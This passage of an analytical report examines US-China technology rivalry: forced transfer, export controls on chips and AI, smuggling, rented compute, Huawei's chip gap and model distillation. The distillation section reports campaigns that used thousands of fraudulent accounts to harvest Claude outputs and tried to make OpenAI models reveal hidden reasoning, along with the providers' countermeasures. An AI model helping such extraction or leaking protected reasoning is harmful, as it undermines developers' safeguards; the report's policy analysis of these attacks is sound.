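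Lardy's figures are good evidence that buying was a major channel. They can't rule out pressure, because total payments would be the same if Chinese firms had bought five times as much technology at a fifth of the proper price. Some of the money also went from foreign firms' Chinese subsidiaries to their parent companies. The USTR's $50 billion figure is uncertain too, because nobody can observe what the same firms would have earned without the pressure. Coercion was probably common enough to matter in the industries Beijing cared about, but most of the technology still arrived through ordinary purchases, hiring and imitation.

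Washington put tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods between July and September 2018. In a later update, the USTR concluded that China "fundamentally has not altered" its practices, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Releases Updated Section 301 Report on China's Policies and Practices*. In 2019 China passed a law forbidding officials to force technology transfer by administrative means.

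### China as the owner

China now protects its own technology. Since 2001 it has kept a catalogue of technologies that firms may not export or may export only with a licence. In July 2025 it added methods for making lithium iron phosphate (LFP) battery materials to the catalogue. The commerce ministry said these methods were increasingly used in sensitive areas, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025).

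MERICS's *Chinese restrictions threaten Europe's hopes of absorbing battery tech* counts three Chinese restrictions on LFP and five on extracting and processing lithium. LFP batteries meet more than half of the world's demand for electric car batteries, and nearly all of them come from China.

In October 2025 China announced wider controls on goods including high-energy batteries and the machines that make them. It suspended them the next month, after Xi Jinping met Donald Trump. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (Business Standard, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10*, 2026). The separate licensing rules of July 2025 remain in force.

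The European Union wants to learn from Chinese firms much as China learned from European ones. Under its proposed Industrial Accelerator Act, foreign investments above €100 million in batteries, electric cars, solar panels and critical raw materials could face a 49% ownership cap, a compulsory European partner and technology transfer. According to *The Industrial Accelerator Act*, an analysis by the law firm Dechert, the rules would apply to investors from countries with more than 40% of world capacity, which in practice means China. Beijing has criticised the rules. So far Europe has done no better with batteries than China did with cars. Foreign battery factories have filled gaps in Europe's supply but passed on only modest know-how, according to Delors Centre's *Selective Conditionality* (2026). Chinese licensing may now limit what the factories' owners can share, even if European law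 requires them to share it.

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), firms could not export the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, or of AI agents that serve defence and critical infrastructure. They would need a licence to export designs for AI chips built in stacked layers. The trade law professor Cui Fan told the newspaper that other countries were restricting China's research and forcing it to transfer technology. The United States had made nearly the same complaint about China in 2018.

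The draft is narrower than it sounds. It would cover putting a restricted model on servers abroad but not selling access to it through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Open-source exports would get simpler licensing, and anything already published would be exempt, so foreign users would keep the Chinese models they have already downloaded. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement, and public comments closed on 15 November. Officials may go further with future models. In July they discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including some not yet released.

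## Can control of advanced chips preserve the lead?

The AI export rules that China proposed in October 2026 resemble those the United States has applied to chips since 2022. The American rules hurt more, because a few companies make the machines and parts that every leading AI chip needs, and none of those companies is Chinese. Whether the American rules can preserve the West's lead depends on how many chips they keep out of China and how soon China can make its own.

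### Where the supply chain narrows

To make an AI chip, TSMC prints Nvidia's design many times onto a silicon wafer, cuts the wafer into dies (single pieces of silicon) and packages the dies with high-bandwidth memory. China has trouble replacing each part of this process.

ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines are the hardest to copy. Each one fires a laser at 50,000 drops of molten tin a second, and the hot tin gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so it travels through a vacuum and bounces off mirrors that the German firm Zeiss polishes to within a fraction of a nanometre. ASML had a prototype in 2001, but the first chips made with EUV didn't go on sale until 2019. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China.

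High-bandwidth memory limits how fast a chip can run an AI model. To produce each token (a word or a piece of one), the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. For a model with 100 billion weights of one byte each, that is 100 gigabytes per token. Nvidia's 2024 H200 chip reads 4,800 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most 48 tokens a second for one user, however fast it calculates. Memory may already have held Huawei back more than processors did. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of memory (cited in McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank).

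TSMC's advantage comes from what its engineers have learned by producing chips in volume. Samsung and Intel also own EUV machines, yet most designers of AI chips choose TSMC. Nvidia's advantage comes partly from CUDA, a software platform it has developed since 2006 that most AI developers use to program its chips. Developers who switch to Huawei's chips have to convert their code and test it again.

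American law applies to many of the foreign companies in this chain. Under the foreign direct product rule, Washington claims authority over goods that companies make abroad with American technology, and in 2020 it used this rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. But Washington needs its allies' help to restrict chipmaking machines. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their limits on these machines in 2023, months after the US did, and Chinese firms used the delay to stock up. China accounted for 49% of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024.

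### Printing small features without EUV

China's chipmakers use the previous generation of machines, which print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The closest spacing of lines that a machine can print in one exposure is

spacing = 2k × wavelength / aperture

where the aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k is a number that engineers can push down to about 0.28. The best DUV machines have a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, which gives a spacing of 80 nanometres. For EUV, with 13.5 and 0.33, the formula gives 23, though in practice factories need a little more.

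The finest wiring in TSMC's 7-nanometre process has a spacing of 40 nanometres. A DUV machine can print this if the factory makes one set of lines and then a second set in the gaps, as TSMC did in 2018. TSMC's 5-nanometre process has a spacing of 28 nanometres, which takes two rounds of doubling with DUV. Each round adds steps that deposit and etch material, and every new layer must line up with the last to within a few nanometres.

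More steps mean more defects, and defects hurt large chips most. A common approximation for the yield, the share of dies that work, is

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

With 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre, about 90% of phone chips measuring one square centimetre work, compared with about 50% of AI dies measuring seven. If the extra steps double the defects, the share that works falls to 82% for the phone chips and 25% for the AI dies. These defect rates are illustrative, as SMIC doesn't publish its own, and chipmakers rescue some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts. The extra steps also take up machine time, so the factory finishes fewer wafers. SMIC can therefore make chips for Huawei's phones much more easily than it can make Huawei's AI chips.

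SMIC's newest known process is N+3. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found it in a Huawei phone in December 2025 and judged it a step beyond 7 nanometres but clearly less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. Huawei was selling phones with a 5-nanometre TSMC chip in 2020, so five years later it had still not regained that density.

China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype earlier that year, with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had made no working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

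ASML took 18 years to get from a prototype EUV machine to commercial chips. China should need much less time, because it knows that the design works and has hired people who have built it. Vienna had the same advantages when it copied Saxony's porcelain within ten years. But an EUV machine has over 100,000 parts, and China would have to find substitutes for suppliers such as Zeiss as well as for ASML.

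### Four years of changing rules

| Date | American rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on chips at or above the level of Nvidia's A100, and on tools for advanced factories | Nvidia made the H800 for China, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits based on processing power | Nvidia made the much weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | Ban on high-bandwidth memory and more tools | Huawei drew on its stocks of memory |
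| April to August 2025 | Licences for the H20, which Washington first withheld and then granted | Beijing told firms to avoid the H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Beijing held back most of the chips |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese firms | Existing data centres must obtain a licence within 90 days |

The rules tightened unevenly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up licensing for chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but it took until November 2026 to repeal most of it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

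President Trump approved sales of the H200 in December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, previously the best Nvidia chip China could legally buy. Washington cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 and charged a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, pressed his staff to approve the sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

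Beijing then kept most of the chips out. In early November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while the Chinese government withheld approval for large imports, according to two Reuters sources cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them. It gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

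The stock in Hong Kong is large by Chinese standards. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, performed about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. The H200 is similar to the H100 but has faster memory, so 600,000 H200s are worth at least a million 910Cs. That is as many AI chips as Huawei will make in all of 2026, according to McGuire's middle estimate.

### Smuggled chips

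Chinese organisations have also obtained chips illegally. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia (Fortune, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty. American officials suspect that a Bangkok company central to Thailand's national AI effort helped, and that Alibaba was among the final customers, according to Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026). Seizures have been far smaller, such as the more than $50 million seized in a case in which a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty (Department of Justice, *‘Operation Gatekeeper’ Disrupts Trafficking Network and Seizes More Than $50 Million*). Chinese universities on American blacklists have also obtained Nvidia chips (Yang, 2026, *Blacklisted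 Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*).

Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If the median is right and most of those chips were about as powerful as the H100, together they had more computing power than the 200,000 AI chips that the US Commerce Department expected China to make in 2025.

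The best-known case is Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. It spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors and allegedly gave Chinese companies access to them or re-exported them to China, according to a New York Times investigation (summarised in Tom's Hardware, *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*). Nvidia denied at the time that Megaspeed had ties to China. American authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). But Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after that (Stanciuc, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, 2026). Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers, so a buyer it drops may still find a supplier.

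The affair reached Nvidia's leadership because Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed in 2024, had an undisclosed relationship with Jensen Huang. (They are not related.) American officials suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang resigned in mid-November 2026, and the board reinstated him on 23 November, according to Orton (2026), *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by him.

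Huang answered questions from congressional committees in private for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. By the committees' count, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times (PBS News, *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall*, 2026). He had previously said he was certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China (CBS News, *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*).

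Two days later he testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He said he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so, and that he had never given Alice Huang confidential information. He conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of lying to justify his sales to China, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

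Nvidia's earlier assurances are poor evidence that little smuggling took place, since the man who gave them now says he doesn't know or can't remember. The testimony doesn't settle what Nvidia knew.

### Rented chips

A Chinese company doesn't need to smuggle a chip if it can rent one abroad. McGuire notes that until recently American rules let Chinese firms use restricted chips through cloud services as long as they did not own them. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that Chinese developers had used data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand in this way.

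A rule that came into force on 19 November 2026 aims to stop this. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there. They also need a licence for any shipment of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. BIS normally writes its own rules, but it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written this one (BIS, 2026).

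"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. DeepSeek trained its December 2024 model, V3, on 2,048 H800 chips, which have the same processing power as H200s. Together they would exceed the threshold by a factor of 2.7. The largest data centre operating in late 2025 had the equivalent of 275,000 H200s. The rule should therefore cover any data centre that a Chinese company could use to train a leading model.

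A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips in each of several data centres, but the rule adds them together if the centres are linked to share work, and training one model across unlinked centres is slow. A greater weakness is that the rule depends on what the exporter knows. Megaspeed's suppliers could have said truthfully that their customer was in Singapore. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about earlier rentals contestable, so companies may challenge them. Data centres that were already renting to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

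### How far behind are Huawei's chips?

In December 2025, McGuire compared the published plans of Nvidia and Huawei. Nvidia's best chip was then about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and he expected the ratio to reach 17 in the second half of 2027. He also estimated output in two cases, one in line with the highest public figures for Huawei and the other with double those figures.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
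|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the high case for 2027, Huawei makes about 40% as many chips as Nvidia, but its chips provide only 2% as much total computing power, so its average chip is about a twentieth as powerful. To close that gap, Huawei would need better chips rather than more of them, and SMIC cannot yet make better ones.

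Even the 2025 figures may overstate what China's factories can make. TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. A 910C uses two dies, so that was enough for almost 1.5 million chips, more than either figure for Huawei's total 2025 output. Huawei's 2026 chips are individually less powerful than the 910C, which McGuire takes as a sign that SMIC is struggling to replace TSMC.

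In September 2026 Huawei said that the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, would arrive in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026) ("Huawei is speeding up the release of powerful AI chips"). Each 960 is supposed to be about twice as powerful as its predecessor. By the specifications Huawei published in 2025, that would match Nvidia's H200, which came out in 2024, so Nvidia's lead on a single chip would be about three years. The earlier release would also cut McGuire's 17-fold gap to about 13-fold, if Nvidia keeps to its own schedule.

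Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. One of its systems links 384 Ascend 910C chips, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's. It has also developed its own memory and is looking for customers in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). But large clusters need many chips, and Huawei is short of them. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at the September launch that supply could not keep up with demand. This shortage is the main weakness in its plans, because launching chips earlier does not ensure that Huawei can make enough of them.

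### Do the controls speed up self-reliance?

Critics say the controls have given Huawei the market it needed. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years, and called the controls a failure. By October he put it at zero. Chinese developers who would have chosen Nvidia now have to make Huawei's chips work, which improves Huawei's software and pays for its research. Investors seem to agree that the controls help Chinese AI chip suppliers, whose shares rose sharply in late November 2026 as American rules tightened, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*.

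The argument is right about the direction, but Nvidia's market share measures who sells chips in China, not how much computing power China has. If Nvidia's sales fall by a million chips and Huawei's rise by 200,000 weaker ones, Huawei's share rises sharply while China gets 800,000 fewer chips.

Scarcity may also have pushed Chinese developers to build models that need fewer chips, and DeepSeek's V3 is the usual example. The model has 671 billion weights but, because it uses a mixture-of-experts design, only 37 billion of them are active for each token. It compresses the data it keeps about earlier text to save memory, and it does much of its arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers. DeepSeek's engineers also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 chip to manage traffic between chips, in order to compensate for the slow links that American rules had imposed on the H800.

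The final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $5.6 million. Meta had used 30.8 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model of broadly similar ability that came out five months earlier. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of earlier experiments, staff and the chips themselves, and Meta's design was unusually wasteful because it used every weight for every token. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly what anyone should have expected from the industry's normal fall in costs. (Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and he was arguing for stricter controls.)

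Limited access to advanced chips clearly influenced what DeepSeek worked on. It is less clear that it sped up Chinese research overall, since Google researchers had developed mixtures of experts years earlier and American companies also have strong reasons to cut costs. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies can adopt them. If a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips finds a way to do three times as much with each, it has three-tenths of the leader's effective computing power until the leader adopts the same method, and then it is back to a tenth.

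DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, and other Chinese developers have blamed the shortage for late releases. McGuire takes this as evidence that the controls work. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) similarly argued in 2025 that the controls' failures came mostly from loopholes and weak enforcement. For example, the H800 was legal for a year, and Huawei used intermediaries to get its dies from TSMC.

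McGuire was probably wrong about Beijing, however. In December 2025 he thought it was almost certainly refusing the H20 to win permission for better chips. It then got permission for the H200 and kept those out too. The Chinese government seems willing to give up a year's worth of computing power to protect Huawei's market.

This also weakens Huang's long-standing argument that selling to China would keep its developers dependent on American technology, because Beijing can refuse the chips. Lifting the controls now would not restore Nvidia's 95% market share in China.

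### What would China have had without controls?

Before the controls, China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire. Since 2022 China has received about 10% of the world's AI compute, compared with 72% for America. If China had kept its old share, it would now have two to two and a half times as much compute as it does.

The computing power that developers use for the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year, so a ratio of computing power can be turned into time:

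months = 12 × ln(ratio) / ln(4.2)

A ratio of 2 gives just under six months and a ratio of 2.5 gives nearly eight. The controls have therefore set China back by roughly six to eight months of growth in compute. The true figure could be lower, because American firms have increased their spending so much that China's share might have fallen anyway. It could also be higher, because without the controls Huawei could still use TSMC's best factories and might now be a serious rival to Nvidia.

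The same formula converts America's sevenfold advantage in compute into a lead of about 16 months. Chinese models are three to eight months behind, so Chinese developers make up at least half of the difference in other ways, such as published methods and distillation. The comparison is rough, since American compute is spread over several competing laboratories and serves far more users. But it suggests that depriving China of six to eight months' worth of compute has extended the American lead in models by less than that, probably by a few months.

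The effect on Chinese chipmaking is harder to see so far. SMIC began making 14-nanometre chips in 2019, about four years after TSMC reached a similar level. It was about five years behind at 7 nanometres, and five years behind with N+3, which is not quite a 5-nanometre process. The lag predates the strictest rules and has grown only a little since. Beijing had also been funding its chip industry since 2014, so it would have pursued self-reliance even without the controls, though with fewer willing customers. The controls have mainly reduced the number of advanced chips that SMIC can make.

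That should change at the next step. In 2018 SMIC ordered an EUV machine, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not let ASML deliver it. TSMC began producing 3-nanometre chips at the end of 2022, so SMIC would need to produce an equivalent by the end of 2027 to stay five years behind. It would have to use DUV machines, because China's own EUV machine will not be ready before 2028 even on the government's schedule.

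Controls on chipmaking machines are also harder to evade than controls on chips. A smuggled chip is small and works once plugged in, but an EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes, and ASML's engineers have to install it and keep it running. But each machine that gets through undermines the controls more than a smuggled chip does, because it can print many thousands of wafers a year.

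## Can the knowledge inside AI models be kept from spreading?

A trained AI model is far easier to move than the machines that make its chips. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, which fits on a portable disk. A copy works as well as the original on any suitable chips.

Selling a model's answers also gives away more knowledge than selling a machine's products. European potters learned almost nothing about firing porcelain from the cups they bought, but a developer who buys an AI model's answers can train another model on them.

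Building a frontier model still takes tacit skill, such as judging which experiments are worth the chips they use. But a researcher who knows that a method works can explain it to new colleagues, who can try it on the chips they already have. By contrast, someone who knows how to cast a turbine blade also needs furnaces, suppliers and years of practice.

### Papers, people and theft

American laboratories published most of their methods until about 2023. That March, OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, design or training method, citing competition and safety. Secrecy did not stop rivals from learning what was possible. When OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning but showed that scores rose with more training and longer thinking. Four months later, DeepSeek published a method for building the same kind of model. It had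 already described one of the main techniques in February 2024.

An open-weight release gives away the finished model but usually not its training data. Chinese developers once gained most from such releases. For example, the Beijing start-up 01.AI based its 2023 Yi models on the design of Meta's Llama. American companies now increasingly use Chinese open models because they are cheaper, according to an Axios report cited in Zhang's *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (2026).

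People also take knowledge with them when they move. California doesn't enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Some researchers move from America to China. Yao Shunyu worked at OpenAI before he joined Tencent, and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University.

Theft is harder to observe. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage. He had copied more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while starting a company in China. A thief who took a model's weights instead would have a finished model but not the data or experience used to build it, so they would advance once and then start to fall behind again.

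### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google named the method in 2015.

A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If the teacher gives a word probability p and the student gives it q, training adjusts the student to reduce

loss = −Σ p × ln(q)

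where the sum runs over all possible words. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 95%, Sydney 3% and everything else 2%, while the student gives them 60%, 35% and 5%. The loss is 0.58. It falls to 0.23 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, and it can't go lower.

A company distilling its own model can see all these probabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from an association of leading AI developers, notes that such a company can also train the student on the teacher's inner workings. An outside customer usually gets only the text. Training on the text also works because it is sampled from the same probabilities, but it takes more examples.

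Developers also use American models to write new training examples, supply worked reasoning, clean data and grade a weaker model's attempts, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (June 2026). Grading matters most on long tasks. A simple program can check a sum, but judging whether a large piece of software still works after someone has rewritten it in another language takes a strong model.

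### Can a student pass its teacher?

Pure imitation can't make a student model better than its teacher, because the training loss is lowest when the two are identical. A developer can do better by, for example, checking the teacher's answers. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of mathematics problem 40% of the time. If the developer asks eight times and keeps only answers that a program confirms, the chance of getting at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%. A student that learns from those solutions may become more reliable than the teacher. But on problems that the teacher never solves, there are no correct solutions to learn from, and the developer has to make progress with its own research and chips.

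Two American experiments show that how much a model gains from training on another model's answers depends heavily on the model being trained. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' answers nearly as good as ChatGPT's, but tests showed that the models had mostly learned its style and closed little of the gap in ability. In January 2025 a team led from Stanford trained a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, on just 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by a Google model. The trained model beat an early version of OpenAI's o1 at competition mathematics. The likely explanation is that Qwen had already learned plenty of mathematics in pre-training, and the examples taught it to reason with that knowledge at greater length.

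Distillation therefore helps already capable developers most, as Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity would predict. In the catch-up model, it raises c, the speed of borrowing, but doesn't change s, the follower's own progress. A distiller also learns from an older model than the leader's latest. By September, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use.

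### The accusations of 2026

In February, Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026) reported a memo in which OpenAI told American lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported over 16 million exchanges (each a request and a reply) with the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million to the Chinese developer MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

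Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported much larger numbers. The daily averages below are calculated as if activity ran through the whole period.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
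| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

That is about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times February's total, though better detection may explain some of the rise. The count may also overstate how much training data the firms gained. Anthropic found that Moonshot was passing some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but perhaps not all. Z.ai used Claude largely to clean material it had already collected.

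At the end of September, OpenAI alleged in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that operators had been trying since early July to make its models reveal their hidden reasoning. The campaign involved 16,000 requests from 4,000 accounts, according to Downing (2026) in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. These numbers are far smaller than Anthropic's, but hidden reasoning is more useful to a distiller than ordinary answers. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI linked part of the campaign to Moonshot without offering hard evidence.

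Outsiders can't check either company's logs, and both compete with the firms they accuse. Anthropic also cites distillation when it campaigns for export controls. But Anthropic says other companies saw the same operators on their own systems, and Google has reported similar activity without naming anyone. In a joint advisory in September, three American security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' strategy.

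### How much does distillation explain?

Large-scale distillation almost certainly took place, but its effect on Chinese models is much less certain. The published figures support weaker conclusions than the accusers draw.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, an American research non-profit, estimated that February's 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. By Epoch AI's estimate, DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion. A third of Lambert's total would be eight to 21 times R1's data, or about one order of magnitude more, not the "orders of magnitude" that CNAS concludes. The three firms' shares were also very unequal. DeepSeek had less than 1% of the exchanges, or at most four billion tokens, which is less than it used for R1.

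Lambert's total of 400 billion tokens is also under 3% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, the model R1 was built on. Distilled answers at anything like that volume can't have replaced pre-training, but they could make up most of the data for post-training, where many recent gains have come from.

CNAS also argues that distillation would be a "remarkable strategic error" for firms in such a competitive market if it didn't help them. But even a modest improvement would be worth the expense. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a strong model's output, 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million, while a leading system costs hundreds of millions.

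A clean test of how much distillation helps would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS accepts that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that a full-scale test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It also accepts that comparing finished models doesn't settle the question. For example, Chinese models do better on coding and science benchmarks than on abstract puzzles, but that may be because coding and science skills are easier to distil or because Chinese developers concentrate on what customers pay for.

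In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. According to the review, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), distillation had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. They warned that relying too heavily on the method could stifle original work. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models.

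Chinese researchers are evidently open about distillation. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes similar papers on imitating the reasoning of Western models. But Reuters was looking for distillation, so its documents can't show how common it is among all Chinese projects, and the papers it describes mostly concern small models. The people Reuters interviewed disagreed about distillation's importance. An American official said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

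America's extra chips should give it a lead of about 16 months, but Chinese developers make up eight to 13 of those months. That gain is a rough upper limit on what distillation contributes, because published methods and the developers' own research account for part of it. Distillation is probably worth some months, but nobody has the data to say how many.

### The delays of November 2026

American developers have made distillation harder this year. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning, blocks requests that look like part of a distillation campaign and asks suspicious customers to prove their identity. If these safeguards work, new Chinese models should arrive later or be weaker.

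The first signs of this appeared in late November. Two people told Reuters that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, and one of them partly blamed the safeguards (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Another source said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot too, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

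The American rule of 19 November on renting chips to Chinese companies is very unlikely to have caused Z.ai's missed date, because it had been in force for only a week when Reuters published its report, and data centres already serving Chinese firms have until February to obtain a licence. One source said the rule could push GLM-5.5 from the end of the year into early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, which would put Kimi K4 around mid-2027. Moonshot is more exposed than Z.ai, which has begun running its own data centre on Chinese chips. Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3, according to a report in The Information cited by Cornelißen (2026) in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* ("GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 will probably come later").

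The known effects of the safeguards are an unspecified slowdown at Moonshot and a delay of some weeks to one model, which one person attributes partly to the safeguards. The doubled interval is a forecast about compute that assumes a complete cut-off, which hasn't happened.

Even the delay of some weeks may have another cause. GLM-5.5 is about four times the size of the 750-billion-parameter model on which Z.ai built GLM-5.4, its stopgap release that month, and very large models often run late. Meta postponed its biggest Llama 4 model in 2025 without any such obstacles. A chip shortage alone also seems able to delay a model. Tencent, which isn't among the six firms the American agencies named, also announced a delay in November, which an analyst at Counterpoint Research blamed on the chip curbs, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

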